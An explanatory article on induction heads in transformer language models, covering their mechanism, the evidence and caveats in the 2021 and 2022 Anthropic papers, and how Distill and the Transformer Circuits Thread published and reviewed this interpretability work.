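# How Distill, the Transformer Circuits Thread and open tools made induction heads a standard first exercise in mechanistic interpretability

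## What is an induction head?

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated patterns. When a word or part of a word reappears in a text, the component finds what followed it last time and makes the model more likely to predict the same continuation. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described induction heads in two papers published on their own website in December 2021 and March 2022. Finding one in a small model has since become a standard first exercise for people entering the field of mechanistic interpretability.

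Training produces a neural network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, without showing what they compute. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use those weights and the network's internal activity to work out which algorithms it runs. In the Anthropic paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this understanding would explain present safety problems in language models and help people anticipate new ones. The usual unit of study is a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. An induction head is one half of a two-part circuit.

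### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the 2021 paper). Most common words are single tokens, while rarer words consist of several. At each position in a text, the model produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

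Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the vector for that position's token. Every layer reads from this sum and adds its result back in, and the model computes the logits from the final sum.

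The residual stream is the channel through which layers pass information to later layers, and it does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues put its width at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Separate pieces of information, such as the token itself and a record of the token before it, can therefore sit at the same position without interfering, which the induction circuit depends on.

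A standard layer contains attention heads and a block called an MLP. The MLP works on each position separately, so only the attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. The heads run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. In a later Anthropic paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the small models had 12 heads per layer, and the largest model had 40 layers with 40 heads each. Much of the early work used attention-only models, which leave out the MLPs because their contribution is harder to analyse.

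### Inside an attention head

A head has a query-key part, which sets the positions it reads from, and an output-value part, which sets what it copies from them. The arithmetic is short. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of transformers with hand-written weights, give the standard form. Let x_i be the residual stream at position i. The head multiplies it by learned matrices to obtain three vectors:

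- a query, q_i = W_Q x_i
- a key, k_i = W_K x_i
- a value, v_i = W_V x_i

The attention score from position i to an earlier position j is the dot product of q_i and k_j, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. Softmax then turns the scores for position i into nonnegative attention weights that add up to one. Positions later than i get a weight of zero, so the model's prediction cannot depend on the text being predicted. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and another matrix, W_O, maps the result back into the residual stream.

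The key works like a label on each position, and the query describes the label to look for. If nearly all the attention weight falls on one position, the head in effect copies that position's value. The label can be unrelated to what is copied, because only the matrices W_Q and W_K determine the attention weights, and only W_V and W_O determine what the head moves once those weights are set.

### "Dursley", step by step

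The usual example is the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses it in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, where the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If the text so far, shortened, is "Mr Dursley and Mrs Durs", a good prediction for the next token is "ley".

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into a part of the residual stream that the current token's vector does not use. The residual stream at "ley" then contains both "ley" and the information that "urs" came before it.

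In a later layer, the induction head works from the last position, where the current token is "urs". Its query encodes "urs". Its keys, however, come from what the previous-token head wrote, so each position's label is the token that preceded it:

| Position | Token | Label from the previous-token head | Match with "urs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | none | no |
| 2 | D | Mr | no |
| 3 | urs | D | no |
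| 4 | ley | urs | yes |
| 5 | and | ley | no |
| 6 | Mrs | and | no |
| 7 | D | Mrs | no |
| 8 | urs | D | no |

The attention weight goes to position 4. The output-value part reads the token there, "ley", and raises the logit of "ley" by adding a vector to the last position.

Because the labels are shifted by one position, a head searching for "urs" finds the token that followed the earlier "urs". If the head compared the current token with the earlier tokens themselves, it would find the earlier "urs" and copy that, producing "Dursurs". Elhage and colleagues call this use of one head's output in another head's keys K-composition.

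The procedure does not depend on these particular tokens, so it also works for a surname that never occurred in training and for random strings. When the current token had not appeared earlier in the text, the induction heads in the 2021 paper attended to a special token at the start of the text and had almost no effect.

A token may have been followed by different tokens earlier in the sequence. Yang and colleagues build one version of the algorithm that picks the most recent successor and another that picks the most frequent. In the sequence A C A B D A C D C, the earlier Cs are followed by A and then D, so the most-recent rule predicts D, while the most-frequent rule gives a tie. Trained heads are more complicated than either version. Many match on several preceding tokens at once, which in the Dursley example would mean matching "D" as well as "urs".

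### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, every head computes its keys from the original token vectors, because no earlier layer has written to the residual stream. The key at "ley" can therefore reflect only "ley" and its position in the text, not the preceding "urs" that an induction head has to match.

A one-layer model can still do some copying. Elhage and colleagues showed that one-layer attention-only models amount to tables of word-pair statistics plus what they call skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token changes what is likely to follow the current one. For example, an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in". Some of these patterns closely resemble induction. After the fragment "R", certain heads attended back to the whole word "Ralph" and raised the probability of "alph". But such a head relies on pairings learned in training, so it fails on unfamiliar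 pairs.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, studied the task of outputting, for each token, whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence. They proved that a one-layer transformer can do this only if its size grows at least in proportion to the length of the input, where size is the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the bits of numerical precision. A two-layer transformer can do it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

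The proof uses a puzzle about messages. Alice holds k secret bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice does not know which. If Alice may send only a single message, it has to be at least k bits long. The proof turns this puzzle into a sequence that alternates symbols chosen by Bob with Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. The correct induction answer at the end is then the bit Bob wants. A single attention layer computes that answer from weighted averages over the sequence, and each average splits into a part that depends on Alice's bits and a part that Bob can work out alone. Alice could send her part, suitably rounded, in a message about as long as the transformer is large. A transformer much smaller than k would therefore let Bob learn his bit from a message shorter than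 k bits, which is impossible.

So the theorem rules out a compact one-layer solution for long inputs, but not a very large one-layer model or a compact one that handles only short texts. It also applies only to ordinary attention. Olsson and colleagues built a variant in which each head blends the key at every position with the key from the previous position, in a learned proportion. This replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough.

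### Two definitions

The two Anthropic papers define the term differently. The labels "mechanistic" and "behavioural" come from a later post, *Some common confusion about induction heads*.

- On the mechanistic definition, from the 2021 paper, an induction head is the second half of the two-head circuit. It uses what a previous-token head wrote to find the place where the current token last occurred, and copies the token that came next.
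- On the behavioural definition, from the 2022 paper, an induction head is any head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, and it raises that token's logit. Olsson and colleagues call these properties prefix matching and copying. How the head manages it is left open.

Olsson and colleagues admitted that their first paper had been vague about what counts as an induction head, using the name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They switched to a behavioural test because tracing a circuit through the weights becomes much more complicated once a model has MLPs. The test is strict because it uses random tokens. In ordinary prose, a head might attend to "ley" merely because "ley" plausibly follows "urs", but in a random sequence the only clue to the next token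 is its earlier occurrence. Heads still fall along a continuum, so listing induction heads requires choosing a cut-off on some score.

Every head that fits the mechanistic definition also fits the behavioural one, but some heads fit only the behavioural one. Olsson and colleagues reported signs of another circuit in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In this circuit, an earlier head attends from the current "urs" to the previous "urs" and copies the previous one's position in the text. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends to "ley". It passes the behavioural test without a previous-token head. Callum McDougall notes in his illustrated guide, *Induction heads*, that circuits of this type seem to form less easily, and that some ways of encoding position make them impossible in their usual form. If someone finds a head by its behaviour and then assumes it relies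 on a previous-token head, the explanation may be wrong.

### In-context learning and its two measures

The 2022 paper linked induction heads to in-context learning, in which a model uses the prompt to get better at prediction or at a task without any change to its weights. Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Token-loss difference is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Suppose that over many texts the average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. The difference is 0.4, which means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. Olsson and colleagues used this measure, and said that they chose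 the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. By the 50th token a text has usually revealed its language and type, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token passages they tested. (Papers differ on which loss to subtract from which, so the same result can carry a plus or a minus sign.)

Few-shot accuracy is how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. For example, the correct continuation of "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" is "Lima". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) uses such tasks, including pairing countries with capitals, singulars with plurals, and present with past tenses. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) mainly uses few-shot accuracy, but also reports token-loss difference for comparison with earlier work.

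Olsson and colleagues preferred token-loss difference because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, though they acknowledged that it does not isolate specific behaviours. The two measures can give different results. Copying names and phrases verbatim from earlier in a novel would improve token-loss difference, but copying could not complete the prompt about Peru, because that prompt does not contain "Lima".

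### Ablation

Researchers test whether a component contributes to either measure by removing it, a method called ablation. Olsson and colleagues likened ablation to knocking out a gene. In its simplest form, the researcher sets one head's output to zero and compares the model's loss or accuracy with that of the intact model. Redwood Research used another form, which replaces the head's output with the same head's output on an unrelated text.

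Removing a head can give a misleading measure of its importance. If two heads perform the same function, removing either one may change little, so both will look unimportant. In a model with MLPs, removing a head can also disrupt later components that depend on its typical output, which makes the head look more important than it is.

The way a head is removed also affects how important it appears. For their published comparisons, Olsson and colleagues removed a head's contribution to what later heads copy, but kept its contribution to where later heads attend. This method suits induction heads, which mostly affect the prediction directly, but it would understate the importance of a previous-token head, which contributes to the circuit by steering another head's attention.

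## What did the original papers claim, and on what evidence?

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues claimed that induction heads exist in small two-layer models, work by means of the two-head circuit, and can explain in-context learning in those models. Less than three months later, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are also responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They offered six arguments and graded the strength of each.

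### The two-layer result

Elhage and colleagues took apart one attention-only model with two layers. They first needed to know which second-layer heads used the output of which first-layer heads. For the keys, they calculated this ratio for each pair:

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

W_OV is the first-layer head's output-value matrix, W_QK is the second-layer head's combined query-key matrix, and the double bars mean the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The ratio is large when the second head reads from the part of the residual stream that the first head writes to. Most pairs of heads scored no higher than random matrices would. The exception was a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token and fed the keys of several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads.

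A software bug had distorted this picture. Chris Olah, who led the project, later published a correction showing that two of the induction heads also draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head still held, but the circuit in this model is more complicated than the original diagram showed.

Two further checks supported the explanation. The researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. They also examined the weights. If the explanation is right, the output-value part should make each token raise its own logit, and the query-key part, working through the previous-token head, should give its highest scores when two tokens are the same. Matrices that do this tend to have positive eigenvalues, which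 means they map certain combinations of tokens to positive multiples of themselves. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in the induction heads, both matrices had far more positive ones.

Elhage and colleagues asked whether this second check was circular, since they had chosen these heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head. They answered that the check could have failed, because a strong connection need not be positive. They also warned that positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens.

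All this evidence concerns how the circuit works. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" mostly left for the next paper the question of how much of a model's in-context learning depends on the circuit, but it did say that induction heads appeared to be "a central driver of in-context learning in language models of all sizes".

### The larger hypothesis

Literal copying could not account for most in-context learning, so the hypothesis in the 2022 paper relies on looser matching. Given A* B* … A, such a head predicts B, where A* resembles A and B* resembles B. For example, if A* and B* are English words and A is the French for A*, the head would help predict the French for B*. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet prove mechanistically that induction heads do this in general.

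They had a safety reason for caring about the answer. A model that learns from its prompt may behave differently after a long text than at the start, which makes it harder to predict.

The evidence came from 34 models, each trained once. Some were small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs. Six were what the paper calls full-scale models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were variants with a modified architecture or a different training set, along with controls. The researchers saved 200 snapshots over about 10 billion tokens of training for the small models, but had only 14 or 15 for the full-scale models, most at doubling intervals.

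### The phase change

The first argument is that two things happen at the same time. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Nats measure information using natural logarithms, so a loss difference of 0.15 nats corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 in probability, and 0.4 nats to a factor of about 1.5. Olsson and colleagues called this jump a phase change and compared it to ice melting.

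Induction heads appeared in the same period of training. To detect them, the researchers gave each snapshot a random sequence of 25 tokens, repeated four times, and measured the average attention each head paid to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token. This average is the head's induction score ("prefix matching score" in the paper). In models with at least two layers, some heads' scores rose sharply during the phase change. The one-layer models never formed induction heads, and their token-loss difference stayed low.

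The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which averages over many thousands of tokens. It also affected which tokens the models predicted well. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the ending of "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict once the phrase had appeared. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, as it would for a copying mechanism, because "Mrs" had until then always preceded "Dursley".

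Olsson and colleagues did not think the training schedule had caused the jump, and small models trained only on books went through the same change. Their technical details leave a little more room for doubt, because the small models changed at about 1 to 3 billion tokens and the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion. A scheduled cut in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, came after the change, at about 5 billion tokens.

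The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant of nature either. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different batch sizes (B, the number of text passages per weight update) and context sizes (C, the length of each passage in tokens). They also examined existing models of up to 7 billion parameters. The number of training tokens at which induction heads started to form closely followed this formula:

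N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. By this formula, doubling the batch size delays the change by about 55 per cent, counted in tokens, and doubling the context size delays it by about 30 per cent.

The models behind the 2022 result had the same context size and, for roughly the first 2 billion tokens, processed the same number of tokens per update. So it is not surprising that models of very different sizes changed at about the same point. The better evidence is that induction scores and token-loss difference rose together within each model.

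Even so, Olsson and colleagues listed several reasons for caution:

- With only about 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, two changes can seem to coincide when they are merely close together.
- Both changes may have a common cause. At this point, for instance, models may first learn to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms.
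- A constant token-loss difference does not imply a constant mechanism. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving during training, so a further gain of 0.4 nats by the 500th probably becomes harder to achieve, and other mechanisms may come to contribute to it.

Over 75 per cent of the final token-loss difference formed during the phase change window. Because of these confounds, the researchers thought it naive to credit that whole share to induction heads. They also thought the case for induction heads was stronger in a model that had just gone through the phase change than in one at the end of training.

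### Smeared keys

For the second argument, the researchers intervened. They used the modified architecture with blended keys, in which even a single layer can form induction heads:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here k_j is the key at position j, and α is a number that the model learns separately for each head. The function σ converts α into a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is 1, the head is ordinary. When it is 0, each key comes entirely from the previous token, which gives the head the shifted keys that induction needs. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same.

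If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, a one-layer model with these "smeared" keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it sooner. If they are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model did develop in-context learning, and the two-layer model developed it earlier than an unmodified control.

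The experiment is better evidence than a correlation, but it does not completely isolate induction heads, because smearing the keys makes any attention pattern that depends on the previous token easier to learn. Olsson and colleagues presented smeared-key models of only one and two layers and rated the argument weak for large models. They concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning. Large models might also use other mechanisms, or switch to them later in training.

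### Removing the heads

Olsson and colleagues considered ablation by far their strongest evidence. They ran more than 50,000 ablations on the small models, removing one head at a time and measuring the loss on 10,000 texts.

The method is most convincing in attention-only models, where the logits are, apart from a rescaling, the sum of one term for each head and one for the current token. The current token's term contains nothing from earlier text, so all in-context learning must come from the heads, and removing a head's term is a reasonable way to measure its share. Induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning in these models from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

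Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. This is probably because some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of language and from the earlier text, so when an ablation damages the general knowledge, the earlier text improves predictions more. Token-loss difference can therefore rise when a model gets worse, which is a reason not to treat it as a simple measure of ability.

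The results in small models with MLPs supported the same conclusion but were harder to interpret, because in-context learning there can also come from interactions between heads and MLPs. Olsson and colleagues said this evidence only suggested that induction heads are the main mechanism. They also reported two exceptions they could not explain. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head had an effect much like reversing the phase change.

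"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of the full-scale models because they would have required too much compute. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test takes longer, so the compute for a full set of ablations grows with the number of parameters to the power of about 1.33. A model a thousand times as large therefore needs about ten thousand times as much compute to test. As a result, the paper lacks its most direct kind of evidence for the models that its main hypothesis is about, and other researchers had to supply that evidence later.

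### Translation and pattern matching

The fourth argument concerns large models. If induction heads can do more than copy, it is more plausible that they account for a wide range of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues looked for examples in their 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter model and described three heads, one of which simply copied repeated text.

Another head helped with translation. The researchers gave the model the same sentence about a temple in English, French and German. As the model processed a later version, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word, jumping back and forth where the word order differed. It also passed the random-token test, with an induction score of 0.85. Its copying score was much lower, at 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even when the head attended to the right word, it did not always raise the logit of the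 translation directly, and the researchers guessed that later layers had to process its output.

The third head matched patterns. Each line of the test text combined a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for the type of combination. "April frog", for instance, was type 0, like every other month with an animal, while "blue pear" was type 3. To predict the number, the head had to find an earlier line of the same type, even when a line of another type shared a word with the current one. It put about 65 per cent of its attention in the right places. Attention spread evenly over the earlier numbers would put roughly a quarter there, if the four types were equally common. This head scored 0.94 for induction and 0.69 for copying. (The paper places it in layer 8 in the table of scores and in layer 26 in the description.)

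These examples show that a head can satisfy the behavioural definition and also do something more abstract. Because the researchers selected them and called them anecdotal, the examples do not show how common such heads are. The researchers also did not remove the translation head to see whether the model could still translate. They rated the argument as showing plausibility only.

### Reasoning from the mechanism and from small models

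The fifth argument is based on how induction heads work. An induction head has more text to search as the context gets longer, so it should help more with later tokens, which is what token-loss difference measures. This is a good reason to believe that induction heads contribute something in models of any size, but it does not show how much they contribute.

For two-layer attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues went further and argued that there was no serious alternative to induction heads as the explanation for in-context learning. The only other candidates were simple copying heads, but one-layer models have those too and show little in-context learning. This elimination does not carry over to larger models, which have many more components. The 2021 paper had fully traced only one induction head through the weights, and the researchers could not yet do the same in any model with MLPs.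 They hypothesized that the more abstract heads use the same mechanism on richer information, matching meanings instead of tokens.

The last argument is an extrapolation from small models to large ones. Every model with at least two layers went through a phase change, formed induction heads and ended up with about the same token-loss difference. If large models used a different mechanism, the researchers would have expected some sign of it in the measurements.

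The measurements may not have been sensitive enough. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about the same in a two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion parameters. The large models predicted better throughout the text, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before this comparison begins. Olsson and colleagues tried other pairs of positions and again found little variation with size. A measure that varies so little between these models is unlikely to reveal a change of mechanism between them.

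Induction heads formed in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but most formed in the first half of the network in the 24-layer and 40-layer models. Full-scale models with more than 16 layers contained a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its logit, so they did not count as induction heads. The researchers did not determine what these heads do.

The alternative explanation that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling builds on their earlier worry about a common cause. Larger models have room for more kinds of circuit in which one head uses another's output. If all of these form during the phase change, the other circuits together might contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do in models above some size. The timing would be the same under either explanation, so distinguishing them would take ablations in large models.

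### How the authors graded their evidence

Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence for two claims separately. The weaker claim is that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning. In small models, with or without MLPs, the evidence for it was causal, and they rated it strong. In large models the evidence was correlational and mechanistic, and they rated it medium.

The stronger claim is that induction heads account for most in-context learning. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rated the evidence for this as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models. "Medium" is fairly generous for the large models. The evidence there is mainly that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, as seen in a few snapshots of each model, and the researchers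 themselves had named a plausible alternative explanation for that timing.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its evidence for the hypothesis that induction heads are the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers as "preliminary and indirect" in the abstract and circumstantial in the introduction. It gives two reasons for publishing anyway. First, other researchers could build on the results and establish the claim more firmly. Two outsiders, whose replications appeared with the paper, had begun to do this for the heads themselves. Second, the researchers expected indirect evidence of this kind to become common as interpretability advanced, and they wanted to establish a norm of reporting it even when it was inconclusive.

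## How did Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread carry the result?

Both induction-head papers appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website that Anthropic's interpretability researchers started in December 2021. They modelled it on Distill, an online machine-learning journal that had gone on hiatus that July. Chris Olah co-founded Distill and later led the Anthropic project. He and his colleagues kept Distill's practice of publishing long web articles about very small parts of a network, with outsiders' comments alongside.

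### A peer-reviewed journal for the web

Distill began informally in 2016 and launched as a journal on 20 March 2017, with Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain as founding editors. Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, announced the launch in *Distill* and complained that most academic journals were "stuck in the early 1900s" because they relied on PDFs. Nielsen hoped readers would be able to change a model inside an article and immediately see the effect.

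In other respects Distill worked like an ordinary journal. An editor screened each submission, chose outside reviewers and could reject the article. Distill judged submissions on their contribution to research, scientific integrity and quality of explanation. Editors could not handle their own papers, so a researcher without close ties to the authors did so instead. When Distill published an article, it also posted the reviews on the code-sharing site GitHub, where readers could raise further objections. If the authors ignored a serious one, Distill could display it in the article's margin.

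The journal was small but widely read. In its first yearly update, Distill (2018) reported 12 papers, more than a million unique readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. That average would have placed it in the top 2 per cent of academic journals, though the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes so few papers can be selective.

### The Circuits thread and its curve detectors

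In March 2020, Distill opened a collection on circuits in the form of a "thread", a growing set of short articles and critical comments on one narrow topic. The plan was to go neuron by neuron through InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, the units that make up its layers. Distill chose the format because a single circuit or a small family of neurons was too narrow a subject for a normal machine-learning paper. It asked readers to treat the thread as early-stage, exploratory research.

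Olah and colleagues set out the programme in the first article, *Zoom In* (2020). They proposed that neurons represent meaningful features, that the connections between them form meaningful circuits, and that the same features and circuits recur in different networks. Eight more articles followed by April 2021, some with comments from other fields. One article described how related neurons cluster in separate branches of the network, and two neuroscientists from the University of Edinburgh compared this to the separation of pathways in the human brain, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Anyone could also join the discussion on Slack, where the journal's workspace grew from more than 300 members to more than 600 by January 2021.

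The best example of the method is a study of ten neurons. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, argued that each of the ten responds to curves at a particular orientation and that together they cover all orientations. Several kinds of test supported this:

- The researchers used optimization to generate images that made each neuron fire as strongly as possible. The images always showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety.
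- Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. Images that he labelled as curves tended to be the ones that made it fire strongly.
- When the researchers rotated images of curves, each neuron's response faded as the next one's grew.
- They drew artificial curves, which let them vary orientation and curvature separately. Some simple drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average.

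The neuron the researchers studied most closely often fired weakly at images in which Cammarata had seen no curve. Clear and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of its activity, weighted by how strongly it fired. The researchers attributed much of the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images, and in many of the images they found subtle curves that Cammarata had missed. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawing could alter the response by several standard deviations, and called the neurons fragile.

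They had expected the work to take a week, but it took months. In the follow-up article *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced how the network builds curve detectors from simpler detectors of lines and edges. They then set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and its neurons responded to drawn curves roughly as the originals did. Gorton (2024) returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for separating a network's activity into features, and found that at least some neurons that had resisted interpretation helped to represent interpretable features.

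The work on induction heads followed a similar plan. Elhage and colleagues chose a small family of components, tested it on artificial input (random tokens instead of drawn curves), and traced its algorithm through the weights. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in many models, and connected this to the earlier thread's hypothesis that circuits recur across networks.

### Why the editors stopped

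On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus, which later became indefinite. Olah and Cammarata were among the four people who drafted the statement. The editors had founded the journal believing that interactive articles would flourish once authors could get academic credit for them. After four years they no longer believed this, because they thought liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones were not persuaded by the label of a journal (Distill, 2021).

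They had also misjudged what was holding authors back, which was mainly the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills that such articles require. Distill told prospective authors that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours. Volunteer editors worked over 50 hours on some early articles, helping with diagrams, writing and structure. The journal formally ended its mentoring policy in 2018, but every article still needed a lot of work, and several volunteers burned out.

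So much help also made it hard for editors to be impartial. An editor who had spent weeks improving an article still had to decide whether to accept it, and sometimes had contributed enough to be a co-author. Critics complained about how many articles the editors wrote. The editors thought these articles valuable, but held several back to avoid appearing corrupt.

The editors concluded that most authors would do better to publish their own work. They accepted that peer review can catch errors, filter out weak papers and give junior researchers feedback, but doubted that journals were the best way to achieve this. They argued that most papers have only a handful of readers, the same people journals ask to review them, and that colleagues who comment informally on a draft are often faster and more constructive. They based these judgements on experience, not on any measurement of error rates.

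They did see a case for closely reviewing important and controversial papers. The 2022 induction paper seems to qualify, since its hypothesis is broad and its evidence indirect.

### What the Anthropic thread kept and dropped

Anthropic's researchers explain on the home page of their *Transformer Circuits Thread* that they would previously have submitted their interactive articles to Distill. With the journal on hiatus, they followed the researcher David Ha, who had built standalone websites for research projects. They kept the format of long web articles with interactive figures, and released PySvelte, which connects Python analyses to diagrams in a browser. The site also offered exercises and informal videos for people learning the methods.

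Olsson and colleagues also kept Distill's practice of publishing comments with their 2022 paper, and invited them from outside researchers who were already studying induction heads. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a replication in small models. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, looked for the heads in publicly available models and put an interactive page online where others could inspect every head. Olsson and colleagues had speculated about the shortest context in which induction heads can form, but Lieberum doubted that pursuing this would help interpretability much.

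A replication can be more informative than a referee's report, because the replicator has to make the experiment work. But the authors chose whom to invite, and nobody outside the project could demand another experiment or reject the paper. The acknowledgements thank many outside researchers for correspondence, including the academics Percy Liang and Aleksander Madry. Distill's editors had recommended this kind of informal review, but it left no public record of objections like the one the journal kept for its published articles.

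Anthropic's thread had less independent control than Distill's own Circuits thread, but the difference was smaller than with Distill's main journal. In the Circuits thread, previous authors already decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor decided only if they disagreed. Anthropic's thread removed this last safeguard. It was also less neutral than Distill, whose editors had valued the journal as a place where researchers from several institutions could publish without being on anyone's "home turf". Anthropic's researchers mentioned possible collaborations with other institutions, but the thread has remained a publication of their own team.

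It is hard to say what stricter review would have changed. Referees seldom rerun an author's code, so they might well have missed the software bug in the 2021 paper. An independent editor would have been more likely to notice that the 2022 paper gives conflicting layer numbers for its pattern-matching head. A referee could most usefully have asked for ablations of a few selected heads in larger models, since a full set required too much compute.

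### Which papers also appeared elsewhere

The 2021 framework paper appears only on the thread. The 2022 induction paper also went to arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, in September 2022, about six months after its release on the web. No journal or conference has published either. Posting a paper on arXiv makes it easier to find and cite but does not involve peer review. The PDF also lacks the interactive figures.

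The thread's other early papers were published and cited in different ways. *Toy Models of Superposition*, about how networks pack several features into one neuron, appeared on the site on 14 September 2022 and on arXiv that month. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the field, *Mechanistic?* (2024), cites the arXiv version but lists *Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) as blog posts. The citation that Olsson and colleagues suggested for their own paper names "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal. A newcomer who sees such a reference could easily assume that the paper had passed a journal's review.

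### The thread in 2025 and 2026

The thread now publishes much more, often in shorter pieces. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists four items for 2022 and 19 for 2025. Seven of the 19 were "Circuits Updates", which collect small results, and two were links to Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Six more items appeared between January and 6 July 2026. One was HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying attention heads, so the thread still uses the web as Distill intended.

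In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, the researchers compare the updates to a colleague's few minutes of remarks at a lab meeting and ask readers not to treat them as finished papers. Each post has a named editor, but the editors are close colleagues of the authors. Harish Kamath edited a post co-written by Nick Turner in the May update, and Turner edited one co-written by Kamath in June. In the July 2025 update, Olah revisited the 2021 framework paper using the concept of features, which researchers could not yet extract when he and his colleagues wrote the paper.

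Anthropic presents its major papers to a wider audience. When two long studies of its Claude models came out in March 2025, the company also released a more accessible blog post, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong as well. Outsiders still respond by publishing their own work online. The interpretability company Goodfire tested the papers' method on a mechanism that researchers already understood, and published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* on its website.

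### Do interactive articles help readers?

Distill itself published the broadest review of this question. Hohman, Conlen and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating with Interactive Articles*, drew on research in education, journalism and visualization, and on more than 60 examples. They identified five things that interactive articles can do:

- connect people with data
- make systems playful
- prompt readers to reflect
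- personalize reading
- reduce the mental effort of following a difficult subject

Experiments support some of the techniques. For instance, learners do better when material comes in segments, and quizzes help them remember it.

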